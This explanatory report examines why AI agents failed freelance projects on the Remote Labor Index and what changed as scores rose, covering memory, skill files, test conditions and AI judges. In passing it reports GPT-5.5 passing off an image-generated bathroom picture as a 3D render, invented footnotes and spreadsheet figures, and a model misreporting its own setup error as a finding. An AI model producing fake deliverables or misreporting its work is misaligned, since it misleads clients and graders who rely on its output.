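Training changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the model's error on the current examples:

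new weight = old weight − η × slope

The slope is how fast the error rises as the weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. This rule doesn't account for the weight's role in other tasks, so training on new work can damage older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this happens. For every job, it computes a × x + b × y, where x and y describe the job. In an old job, x and y are both 1 and the right answer is 2, which the model gives when a and b are both 1. In a new job, x is 1, y is 0 and the right answer is 3. Training on the new job raises a to 3 but leaves b unchanged, because b has no effect when y is 0. The model now gets the new job right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2 to 4.

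The model could have learned both skills, since a = 3 and b = −1 would give the right answer for both jobs. Training on the two jobs together would produce these weights. Developers can do the same with large models by mixing old examples into the new training data, although this makes every update more expensive. They can also keep the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, the small set of extra weights that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. The adapter can still change the model's behavior in unwanted ways, but removing it restores the original model.

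A single job also provides very little to learn from. If a client rejects the 28 files of an apartment design without comment, an agent can't tell whether the fault was a missing door or an ugly bathroom. Even if Manus could have learned from the verdict on every RLI project, it would have had only six successes to imitate. People can learn from few examples because they can work out what caused a failure and apply the lesson elsewhere. For example, an architect who forgets one veranda door may start checking all the doors.

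### Examples and written skills

Developers can supply know-how without changing a model's weights, most simply by putting examples in its context window. A client might include three earlier posters with the brief, and the model can imitate their layout and tone. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect ends when the examples leave the window.

Examples help a model only if it infers what makes them good. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast website described asking o3, an OpenAI model, to adapt a Latin textbook chapter so that it prepared students to read Pliny instead of Caesar. The model had the original chapter but didn't infer why it repeated certain words or explained certain points of grammar. This is one person's experience with a model from 2025.

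A skill file, often named SKILL.md, contains written instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. It gives the reasons and steps directly. The instructions for delivering logos might be to draw in vector form, test the logo at a small size and include a black-and-white version. The file may also list which tools to use.

Agents can write these files themselves. The Batch's *Hermes vs. OpenClaw, Cybersecurity Alarms Ring, More-Interactive Conversations* describes how Hermes Agent, an open-source agent that Nous Research launched in February 2026, does this. After Hermes works on a problem for a long time or fixes an error, it writes a new skill if it decides that it succeeded. A background program archives skills that Hermes hasn't used in over 90 days and has a language model decide which of the others to keep, merge or archive. Hermes also keeps one file of the user's preferences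 and another of workflows and lessons learned, so it tries to store knowledge of both the employer and the trade.

The weakness of skills that agents write for themselves is that the agent decides whether it has succeeded, and agents tend to overrate their own work. If Manus had written a skill after every RLI project and judged all of its deliverables good, it would have recorded 39 failed methods for every successful one. Feedback from clients would make such skills far more trustworthy.

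A second agent acting as a critic can give some feedback. But a critic that uses a similar model may have the same gaps in trade knowledge, and it has no information about the client beyond the brief.

The evidence on whether written know-how helps is mixed. In one case in Wang and colleagues' study, written instructions were enough to correct invented spreadsheet figures. In MemoryArena, stored notes helped a small GPT-5 model with web research but hurt it in physics. Those notes recorded facts and earlier results more than trade knowledge, so the MemoryArena results are only a rough guide to how well skill files would work.

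Skills can also do harm. Agent Community's newsletter *Capability Peaks, Infrastructure Builds* (2026) mentions 307 cases, confirmed by hand, in which adding skills made agents worse. It gives no figure for how often skills helped, so we can't tell whether the harm is common. It could happen when an agent follows a skill that doesn't fit the job, or pays so much attention to general advice that it neglects the brief.

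### Patel's argument about learning on the job

In June 2025, before the RLI appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI's inability to learn on the job was the main obstacle to its replacing workers. "The reason humans are so useful is not mainly their raw intelligence," Patel wrote. He credited their ability to build up context, examine their failures and make many small improvements as they practice.

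Patel granted that models can become quite useful during a session as they pick up what the user wants, but this understanding disappears when the session ends. A written summary preserves only part of it, because much of what a worker learns is hard to put into words. Developers could build special training for each skill, but Patel doubted that this would be flexible enough, and saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to today's language models. Patel gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do taxes from start to finish by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance of learning on the job as humans do by 2032.

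Readers' experiences support the argument as it applies to knowledge of a particular employer. One reader wrote that a designer had left with knowledge gained from more than 1,000 hours of conversations with colleagues. The reader expected a replacement to need 6 to 12 months to become as productive, and said experienced salespeople often need 12 to 24 months at a new company.

One commenter objected that machine learning could come to resemble human learning without a fundamentally new method. People see for themselves, or hear from a colleague, that something went well or badly, and then they adjust. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works in a similar way. The commenter thought AI was worse at this because it can't judge its own work reliably and learns too little from each example. Both weaknesses are matters of degree and were improving.

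If this is right, the RLI agents' trouble with learning began with poor checking. An agent that doesn't notice the overlapping text on its dashboard has no reason to do anything differently next time, however good its memory is. Better vision and more careful checking would then also help agents learn on the job.

The same commenter argued that other weaknesses usually limit AI first. In mid-2025, AI did worse at software engineering than people given only three hours, mostly because it was confused or managed the work badly. A person can't gain much job experience in three hours. This objection is especially strong for the RLI, because its projects were separate jobs.

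Another reader thought in-context learning was already the answer in principle. The reader compared a person's career to one very long session and argued that a model with a large enough context window could keep improving in the same way. But the reader admitted that current windows are too short and too expensive, and that models gain a lot from the first few examples but much less from later ones.

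The freelancers' 2,341 hours of experience would come to about 47 million tokens if they had spent it all reading at 250 words a minute. That would fill 47 context windows of a million tokens each. Adding one 4,096-token screenshot a minute would bring the total above 600 million. In a standard language model, the computation needed to relate every token to every other grows with the square of the length, so the text alone would need about 2,200 times as much of it as a million tokens would. The reader estimated that a software engineer's career would come to about a trillion tokens, which is plausible if we count roughly one screenshot every second.

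A writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, agreed with Patel that continual learning is important but expected it sooner. The writer argued that once AI could do most of the programming in AI research, it would speed up the search for better learning methods. In the scenario, developers first retrain their models every week, and later every day, partly on data from real jobs.

Patel has since moved closer to this view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, but mathematics is an unusually favorable case because a computer can check the results. The new forecast is a reason to expect a solution to the learning problem sooner, but it doesn't show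 how much missing know-how hurt the agents of 2025.

### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

Epoch AI has tested agents on work that depends more on employer knowledge. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from the group's own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. Success meant producing something Ho would actually use, and the agents failed all three.

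| Task | Agent | Main problems | Ho's date for a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model | Claude Code | Results far from the original model's; missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about a survey of AI forecasts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Stiff writing, unsupported explanations, factual errors | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | ChatGPT Atlas | Missing and invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

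The article is the best test of know-how, because Ho asked Claude to study the style of earlier posts and then corrected its draft. Over two rounds, Ho gave about forty comments of a sentence or two each. Claude added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and Ho would rather have started again than repaired the result. Ho thought that weak data analysis and graphing had held Claude back, as had too little information about Ho's preferences as a writer. Knowing more about the employer would therefore have helped Claude, but probably not enough.

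The other two failures had less to do with know-how. The economic model has more than forty parameters and is difficult to compute, so rebuilding it is mainly a programming problem. Staff do have to learn some tricks to publish an article, such as pasting in screenshots of tables from Epoch's website because Substack can't make tables. But the agents had trouble with much simpler steps. Claude's browser extension couldn't copy a whole document at once, and ChatGPT Atlas made up the text of footnotes that it could have copied.

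Epoch ran a larger trial in October 2026, in which six models tried 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

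In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch could safely hand over a task if a model scored 100%. The researchers warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to taking over the tasks, because they may have met the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

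The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgment or infer a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics but didn't apply their style. Its chart was so crowded that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple. The model may have missed the pattern in the examples or failed to see how crowded its own chart was.

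GPT-6 Astra made a different kind of mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup first, but a careful beginner might also have found the error by reading a few of the failed runs.

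Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A model evidently doesn't need months of experience at the company to do a simple, well-defined task.

Newer models still fell short the following month. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks, and none met the standard for an employee. The two named models were then at the top of Epoch's index of general AI ability, so a model could lead on general tests and still not do one organization's work well.

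The October trial measured how well models work with the background information a new employee would have, not whether they can learn on the job. A person in their first week might also have failed some of the tasks if given one attempt and no corrections. The difference Patel had in mind would appear later, if the person's tenth chart needed fewer corrections than their first and the model's did not.

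## How much the test conditions of 2025 contributed

An agent can have every skill a project needs and still fail because it runs out of time or lacks the right program. The first RLI agents worked under much tighter conditions than the three agents in the Center for AI Safety's rerun, published in the summer of 2026. Some of the 2025 failures may therefore have come from how the researchers ran the agents.

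### The conditions in 2025 and 2026

| Condition | October 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | One hour by default for desktop agents | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending per project | $2.34 on average, never above $30 | Limit of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Graphical desktop | Sonnet 4.5 and one of the two GPT-5 setups; Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had only a command line | Every model |
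| Programs | Little relevant software installed | Over 30 professional programs |
| Graphics processor | None listed | One Nvidia A100 when a task needed it |
| Checking | Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to inspect its files | A second agent reviewed each deliverable |

Manus and ChatGPT agent ran in their makers' own software, so apart from the spending figures, the 2025 column doesn't describe them.

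The 2025 agents spent well under $30, so raising the limit to $50 would have changed nothing unless something also made them work longer.

The time limit is a more plausible obstacle, especially for video and 3D work. A 60-second animation at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames. If a computer without a graphics processor needed 10 seconds to render each frame, the video would take four hours. An agent with a one-hour session could render only 15 seconds of it, even if it started at once. With a graphics processor that rendered a frame per second, the agent could finish the video in 24 minutes, watch it, fix the mistakes and render it again.

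At least one of the RLI's models could work for longer than an hour. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a 2026 blog post by researchers at METR, discusses PostTrainBench, a test in which agents get 10 hours to train a small language model. Sonnet 4.5 and several OpenAI coding models stopped after about two to four hours on average. They probably spent some of that time waiting for training runs, but a one-hour session could well have cut Sonnet off during a long freelance project. Allowing more time would help only so far, because the agents left most of their 10 hours unused even though longer runs tended to score higher.

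Missing software may also have hurt the agents' results. A desktop agent could type commands and might have installed what it needed, but this would have used part of its hour. In 2026 the agents started with programs including Blender for 3D work, Inkscape for vector graphics, Kdenlive for video and MuseScore for sheet music. Inkscape can trace a pixel logo to turn it into a vector one. The agents still lacked some programs that professionals commonly use. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the engineering program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so agents on a Linux desktop have to use less capable alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD.

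In 2025, the command-line agents had image, speech and video generators and were told to let a tool run for at least five minutes before stopping it. Mazeika and colleagues list no such generators for the desktop agents, although Scale Labs writes that all agents had them. If the study's list is complete, Sonnet 4.5 had to draw its pictures with code or a graphics program and had no ready-made way to record a voice-over.

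Some of the restrictions resulted from the models' own limits. Mazeika and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a Google model made for operating programs, but it performed poorly on their desktop because Google had tuned it for web browsers. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro with a command line instead.

Most of the Manus deliverables dated from June 2025, four months before the study came out, and the rest from September. Their age probably made little difference, because Manus 1.5, a later version, also completed six projects, and Manus 1.6 Max completed seven.

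### Why the researchers considered the setup fair

Mazeika and colleagues intended to measure the agents at their best. They adjusted the prompts, supplied tools for multimedia work, and put the better of GPT-5's two results in their main table. Scale Labs said at the launch that the $30 limit kept costs comparable and gave agents "sufficient opportunity to complete their work."

No agent reached $30, which supports the part about money but doesn't show that the agents had enough time. Mazeika and colleagues also expected better results from scaffolds more closely integrated with the models. The 2026 rerun used scaffolds of this kind, with Claude Code for Anthropic's models and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, for GPT-5.5.

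The two finished products, Manus and ChatGPT agent, provide better evidence that the setup was adequate. Their makers had built tools and instructions to suit them, so they should have done clearly better than the other four if the researchers' scaffolds had been the main obstacle. But they averaged 4.5 projects, against 4 for the models in those scaffolds. Better conditions could still have helped the two products, because they may have had time limits of their own and neither company had designed its product mainly for architects or animators.

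A fair test of the products people could buy in 2025 also differs from a test of the most their models could do. The METR researchers would let an AI spend money until its performance stops improving or it has cost more than a person would. Half of the RLI's projects with known prices cost $200 or more, so the 2025 average of $2.34 per project was far too little by the second standard, and so is the usual 2026 limit of $50. The researchers don't blame the people who build such tests, because testing with large budgets is expensive. At the 2025 average, all 240 projects cost about $560 per agent. At the 2026 limits, they could cost $12,000 per model, or $36,000 for Fable 5.

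### The worker-critic loop

The Center for AI Safety describes one change as especially useful for the RLI, a loop in which two agents work on each project:

1. The worker reads the brief and the client's files and makes a first version of the deliverable.
2. The critic, a separate agent, opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief as a demanding client would.
3. The worker revises the deliverable in response to the critic's objections.
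4. The critic checks the new version, and the two continue until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out.

In the tree-care video, for example, a critic looking at the frames could have noticed the garbled caption. The worker could then have covered it with text added in a video editor, which appears exactly as typed.

The loop mainly compensates for one visual weakness, the failure to notice faults in finished work. It also makes an agent keep working after a first draft that it would otherwise have submitted. The agent can then make use of a larger budget, and the Center reports that more spending did lead to better deliverables with the loop in place.

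The loop helps much less with the other part of weak vision, misreading what the client supplied. If the worker mistakes a window for a door in a scanned floor plan, a critic that relies on a similar model may make the same mistake and approve the drawing. The loop also doesn't give agents long-term memory or the ability to learn on the job, because it doesn't save the critic's objections for the next project. The agents of 2026 could therefore score higher on the RLI without a remedy for two of the three weaknesses that Hendrycks and Hausenloy had named.

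When a worker revises until an AI critic finds no more faults, those that remain are mostly ones that AI critics miss. This may partly explain why the Center's AI judge was too lenient toward GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but not toward older models, whose work had probably not been revised this way.

### Comparisons between models and settings

The best score rose from 2.5% in the first results to 15.8% in the rerun, but both the models and the test conditions changed, so we can't tell from those two scores how much each contributed. Some of the scores in between help a little, because less changed from one to the next. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of projects.

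| Agents compared | What changed | Projects completed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 at its default and medium settings | The setting | 5 and 6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | The model, the time limit and the software | 5 and 9 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | The model and the scaffold | 10 and 20 |
| Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | The model and the budget | 20 and 38 |

The GPT-5.2 comparison is the cleanest, since it involves a single model, but a difference of one project means nothing.

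Opus 4.5's result is more informative. The RLI team told Brand and Burnham that they had installed more software and considerably extended the time limit before testing it, yet it completed only nine projects. If a shortage of time and software had been the main reason for the failures of 2025, a newer model with more of both should have done much better. With nine successes, its underlying success rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 7%, so the extra time and software may have helped by a few percentage points.

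The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is harder to interpret because the setup also changed. Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, while Opus 4.8 had the rerun's desktop and critic. The critic may have contributed much of the improvement, or the newer model may have done better work from the start.

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the same time limit and programs, but Fable 5 completed 18 more projects, which is more than half of the 32-project gap between Fable 5 and the Manus of 2025. This is the best evidence that better models account for a large part of the rise. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but its tokens were more expensive, so it couldn't do three times as much work. It might not have had the same lead over Opus 4.8 under the conditions of 2025, when neither model would have had much time to revise its work.

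The even higher scores of November 2026 don't settle how much the test conditions contributed. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in Anthropic's comparison, but doesn't give the time limits, tools or budgets used.

Tests on other kinds of work show that extra spending can help a lot, a little or not at all. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, scores kept rising as agents made more attempts, though the METR researchers had expected them to level off. But RE-Bench agents can usually see their score while they work, so a scaffold can make many attempts and keep the best. An RLI agent has no such score and must rely on its own judgment or a critic's. METR (2026), a review of ways to measure agents' ability, cites research finding that, on tasks without an automatic check, common methods of choosing among attempts stopped improving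 after several hundred attempts.

Running a model at a higher effort setting can even lower its score. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives costs for FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether an AI's changes to a program are good enough for the project to adopt. Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task at its maximum effort and scored lower than at the next setting down. At an even lower setting, it cost $6.72 per task, while the cheaper model Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 per task to reach nearly the same score. A weaker model could make up for some of its disadvantage by doing more work, but it is unknown whether Sonnet 4.5 could have done so on the RLI.

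### How an experiment could separate the two

The simplest experiment would run an old model under the new conditions and a new model under the old ones. For Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5, two of the four necessary results already exist:

| Model | Conditions of 2025 | Conditions of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | Not tested |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not tested | 15.8% |

If Sonnet 4.5 scored 12% under the new conditions, the old ones would have kept it from showing most of what it could do. A score of 3% would suggest that it failed more because of its own limitations than because of the test conditions.

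Even with all four results, we might not have a single figure for how much the conditions contributed. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 scored 4% under the new conditions and Fable 5 scored 6% under the old ones. The new conditions would then add 1.9 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5, about a seventh of the total rise of 13.7 points, but 9.8 points for Fable 5, nearly three-quarters of the rise.

An uneven effect like this is quite likely, because 24 hours are of little use to an agent that can't tell what is wrong with its draft. METR also sees some reason to think that newer models have the greatest advantage when spending is high, where they can reach results that were almost impossible for older models at any price. The effect on Sonnet 4.5 is the relevant one for explaining the failures of 2025.

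A larger experiment could add the longer session, the programs, the desktop and the critic one at a time. Removing the critic from Fable 5 would especially help test the vision explanation. If overlapping text and misspelled captions returned while the agent still read the client's files correctly, that would suggest the agent wasn't checking its work.

Researchers could also run each model at several budgets, such as $2, $10 and $50, to find where more spending stops helping. METR recommends telling agents their budget in advance, because the best way to use a day differs from the best way to use a week. It also recommends counting every expense, which for the RLI would include the cost of the graphics processor. The judges should not know which conditions produced a deliverable.

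The RLI has enough projects to detect a large effect but not a small one. If Sonnet 4.5 went from 5 completed projects to 20, the increase would be very unlikely to be luck. An increase from 5 to 10 could easily be luck, so researchers would also need judges to compare the old and new deliverables directly, as they do for the Elo scores.

With the $50 limit, testing Sonnet 4.5 under the new conditions would cost at most $12,000 in model fees. Judging the results would take about 137 hours of human work, assuming three judges per project and the average judging time of 2025. The Center for AI Safety plans a more careful study of how spending affects results, but has so far published results for only one budget per model.

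## What still failed as the best score rose to 41.3%

The best score on the RLI rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. The table shows the main steps and converts the percentages into numbers of projects.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
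| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Progress was slow at first, and newer models didn't always do better. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out after the first scores, completed only three projects. Four of the six original agents had completed more.

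Fable 5 originally scored 16.1%, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* on July 6. It had completed 35 of the 218 projects tested before the US government restricted access to the model, which kept the researchers from finishing the test. The Decoder notes that even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its score would have been 14.6%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. The Center for AI Safety now gives a score of 15.8%, which matches 38 of 240 projects. If the researchers finished the test without changing any earlier verdicts, Fable 5 completed three of the last 22.

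The Center published the July scores, and people at Scale Labs judged the work. The November scores come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model it released on November 9. Anthropic doesn't say on the page who ran the agents or judged their deliverables. The test probably covered all 240 projects in the collection, because all four percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, while two of them don't match any whole number out of 230.

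Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were only one project apart, which is too small a gap to show that either is better. Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be chance, although its underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 48%. The lead didn't come from a higher effort setting either, since Fable 5.2 ran at "high," which is below its highest setting, while the other three models ran at their highest.

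Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1, but it may not have gained any ability that Fable 5.1 lacked. The RLI gives no partial credit, so a modest improvement in reliability can raise the score a lot. Suppose every project had 28 parts, like the files in the apartment project, and a client would reject the whole deliverable over one bad part. An agent with an independent 94% chance of getting each part right would complete 18% of the projects. With a 97% chance, it would complete 43%. Halving the rate of mistakes would be enough to produce roughly the difference between the two models. Real projects differ in size, and one mistake often leads to others, so this is only an illustration.

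### The ring, the video and the apartment

The Center for AI Safety compared what GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 delivered for the same three briefs. All three models had the same desktop programs and a critic, so comparing them with each other is a better test of the models themselves than comparing them with the agents of 2025 would be.

The client wanted the stone in their engagement ring changed from an emerald cut (a rectangle with clipped corners) to a marquise cut (a narrow oval with a point at each end). The only input file was an image with a photograph of the ring and a table of its specifications. The client ordered an updated 3D model and realistic pictures in rose gold and yellow gold.

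In 2025, an agent submitted pictures of two unrelated rings. Each of the three newer AI models delivered a 3D model and a realistic picture. Fable 5's ring was the best, but its prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, were rounded. The pointed ends of a marquise-cut stone chip easily, so jewelers often cover them with V-shaped prongs. Fable 5 may not have known this, or it may have chosen a shape that was easier to build. Better vision would have helped only if Fable 5 also knew what a jeweler looks for.

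The Center also found the newer models' tree-care videos smoother and better matched to the voice-over. It illustrates this with three still frames from each video, so readers have to rely on its description of the movement and timing.

An agent can match pictures to a voice-over without good vision. Speech-recognition software can produce a transcript with the time of every word, and the agent can use those times in its code to start each scene. Smooth movement is harder to check, because an agent that looks at one frame at a time can't see a character jerk from one position to another. The project came with no pictures for Fable 5 to misread, so its video must have failed because of how the model made or checked it.

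The apartment project starts from a scanned plan, so it is a better test of whether the models had learned to read a client's drawings. The newer models drew more accurate floor plans, which is good evidence that weak vision had become less of an obstacle. Fable 5 drew the best plan, although its larger budget may also have given it more time for corrections.

The Center still thought a client would reject all three of Fable 5's deliverables, but it didn't name the decisive faults in the video and the apartment designs.

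### GPT-5.5's bathroom picture

The Center placed GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture next to the malformed 3D model it was supposed to show. The picture is attractive but would have been of little use to the client.

A render is a picture that a program calculates from a 3D model, in which every object has a definite size and position. If the client wants to see the room from the door, or with a wider sink, the designer moves the camera or widens the sink and renders the room again.

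An image generator can add a convincing sink without calculating whether it would fit between the real walls. A client who approved GPT-5.5's picture would have had no model that a builder could use to construct the room.

Weak vision may have contributed to the malformed model, but it doesn't explain the substitution. GPT-5.5 may have replaced its own render because it could see how bad it looked, or it may have used the image generator from the start, without comparing the results. The Center doesn't report the steps that led to the picture, so it's unclear which happened. In either case, GPT-5.5 handled the missing skill much like the agent that invented spreadsheet figures in Wang and colleagues' study. A client could miss such a substitution more easily than an empty folder.

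### Why the AI judge was too lenient

The fake render also helps explain why the Center's AI judge accepted so much unacceptable work. The researchers had set the judge's threshold so that its acceptance rate matched the human rate for Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max combined. They then applied the same threshold to two newer models.

| Agents | Work that people accepted | Work that the AI judge accepted | Overestimate |
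|---|---|---|---|
| The four older agents | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | 2.3 times |

With other reasonable thresholds, the judge still overestimated GPT-5.5 by roughly three times and Opus 4.8 by about two and a half.

The good match on the older agents doesn't show that the judge accepted the right deliverables. A threshold controls how many pass, so the judge could accept the right number but choose the wrong ones. The Center doesn't report how often the judge and the people accepted the same work. The judge may have rejected older work mainly for faults that were easy to find, such as missing files. Newer models could then have passed by delivering complete sets of files with less obvious faults.

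The AI judge was better at comparing models. The Center reports a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between the judge's ranking and the human one, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The judge correctly placed both newer models well above the older ones. The Center concluded that an AI judge can help track relative progress but can't measure how much work clients would accept.

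To catch the fake bathroom, the judge needed the same skill with 3D software that GPT-5.5 needed to check its own work. An agent that struggles to find the right controls in a screenshot may look only at the picture, which is the most attractive part of the deliverable. A judge with this weakness will tend to accept the faults that a worker with the same weakness fails to notice.

The Center points out that OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval also did worse than people. It agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than they agreed with one another. The gap is fairly small, perhaps because most GDPval deliverables are documents and spreadsheets, which a model can read without operating a 3D program. But agreement and acceptance rates are different measures, so we can't compare the two graders directly.

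### Whether better vision explains the rise

Fable 5.2 is better than its predecessors at visual tasks, but Anthropic also reports improvements in coding and reasoning. The scores of the four November models on other tests give some idea of which improvements might have mattered.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (RLI) | 17.9% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 41.3% |
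| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8% | 71.0% | 64.4% | 73.4% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 83.5% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| Controlling a simulated robot (RoboDojo) | 27.6% | 29.8% | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Changing software (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4% | 42.8% | 45.5% | 49.1% |

Skill at reading charts can't explain much of the difference in how many projects the models completed. GPT-6 Astra read charts almost as well as Fable 5.2 but completed only half as many projects. It read them far better than Fable 5.1 but completed only seven more projects. GPT-6 Astra also scored higher than Opus 5.5 on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the test of judging situations from images and videos, but the two practically tied on the RLI.

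The robot test fits the RLI scores better. A model controls a two-armed robot from camera images, so it has to judge where things are, move an arm and look at the result. An agent works in a similar way when it builds and corrects a 3D model. The four models finished in the same order on the robot test and RLI, with Fable 5.2 far ahead on both. However, they also finished in that order on the programming test FrontierCode 2.0. With only four models, we can't tell whether spatial vision, programming or something else explains the differences in RLI scores.

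Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls Fable 5.2's improvement on the RLI large and important, but notes that Opus 5.5 still leads on some tests in which a judge rates the finished work. On one of them, AA-Briefcase, which tests knowledge work, Opus 5.5 has an Elo score of 1800 and Fable 5.2 has 1785. On the scale that the RLI also uses, this 15-point difference means judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work only about 52% of the time.

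If the two models are about equally good at that kind of work, Fable 5.2 probably gained its extra RLI successes on other kinds of projects. Anthropic describes it as its best model for 3D design, hardware and motion, including animations and educational videos with sound that it makes in code. Design, video and 3D modeling make up much of the RLI. Anthropic also says that the model checks its own work. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often failed to do this. Either improvement could have raised the score. Success rates for each kind of project would help show which one did, but Anthropic gives only the total.

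### Progress without learning between projects

The newer models' success is stronger evidence about memory and learning on the job. The Center for AI Safety describes the tools, time and money the July agents had for each project. It mentions no notes carried over between projects and no way for the agents to learn the human judges' verdicts. Going by that description, Fable 5 completed 38 projects without learning from any of the others.

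Anthropic doesn't describe the memory setup for November. If Fable 5.2 also started each project fresh, then at least 99 of the 240 projects were possible without long-term memory or learning on the job. That is more than 16 times as many as the best agent completed in 2025. In that case, most of those 99 projects weren't impossible for the earlier agents because they lacked these abilities, though the lack may have made some projects harder. An agent that remembered a client's objections to an earlier logo might need fewer drafts for the next one, while a more capable agent without that memory might reach the same result by working longer.

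Missing trade knowledge remains a plausible cause of the failures, because Fable 5.2 may have learned conventions of design or video editing in training that Fable 5.1 didn't know. It would then start every project with more know-how, even though it learned nothing from earlier projects. The RLI scores can't separate such a gain in knowledge from improvements in vision, programming or checking.

A new model's training data might also have included some of the test projects. Scale Labs acknowledges this risk for the ten projects the researchers made public. But even if Fable 5.2 completed all ten for that reason, it must still have completed 89 of the 230 private projects, or 38.7%, so familiarity with the public projects can explain very little of the rise.

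The results provide less evidence about knowledge of a particular employer, and Fable 5.2 still fell short when Hong tested it on Epoch AI's own work.

### The remaining failures

Fable 5.2 failed 141 projects, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each failed about 190. Mazeika and colleagues sorted failures by type in 2025, but neither Anthropic's comparison nor the Center's July update does, so we can't tell whether corrupted and incomplete files have become rare, or whether poor quality now causes most of the rejections. The ring suggests a shift from missing work to subtler faults, but the Center may have chosen its three examples because they were easy to illustrate.

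According to the Center for AI Safety, the July models still could not transcribe music or playtest a game in real time, though both can be quick for a skilled person. Neither failure fits neatly under weak vision, missing memory or a lack of learning on the job. To transcribe a recording, for example, an agent has to hear which notes sound together and how long each one lasts, so even excellent vision would not be enough.

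In a real-time game, an agent may see well enough but react too slowly. Suppose it needs five seconds to take a screenshot, decide where to click and send the click. In the RLI's browser game, an object that falls for two seconds would land before the agent could respond. The agent could slow the game down or write a program to play it, and either method might reveal bugs. But it would still have trouble judging whether the game is enjoyable at normal speed, which the client's customers would quickly notice.
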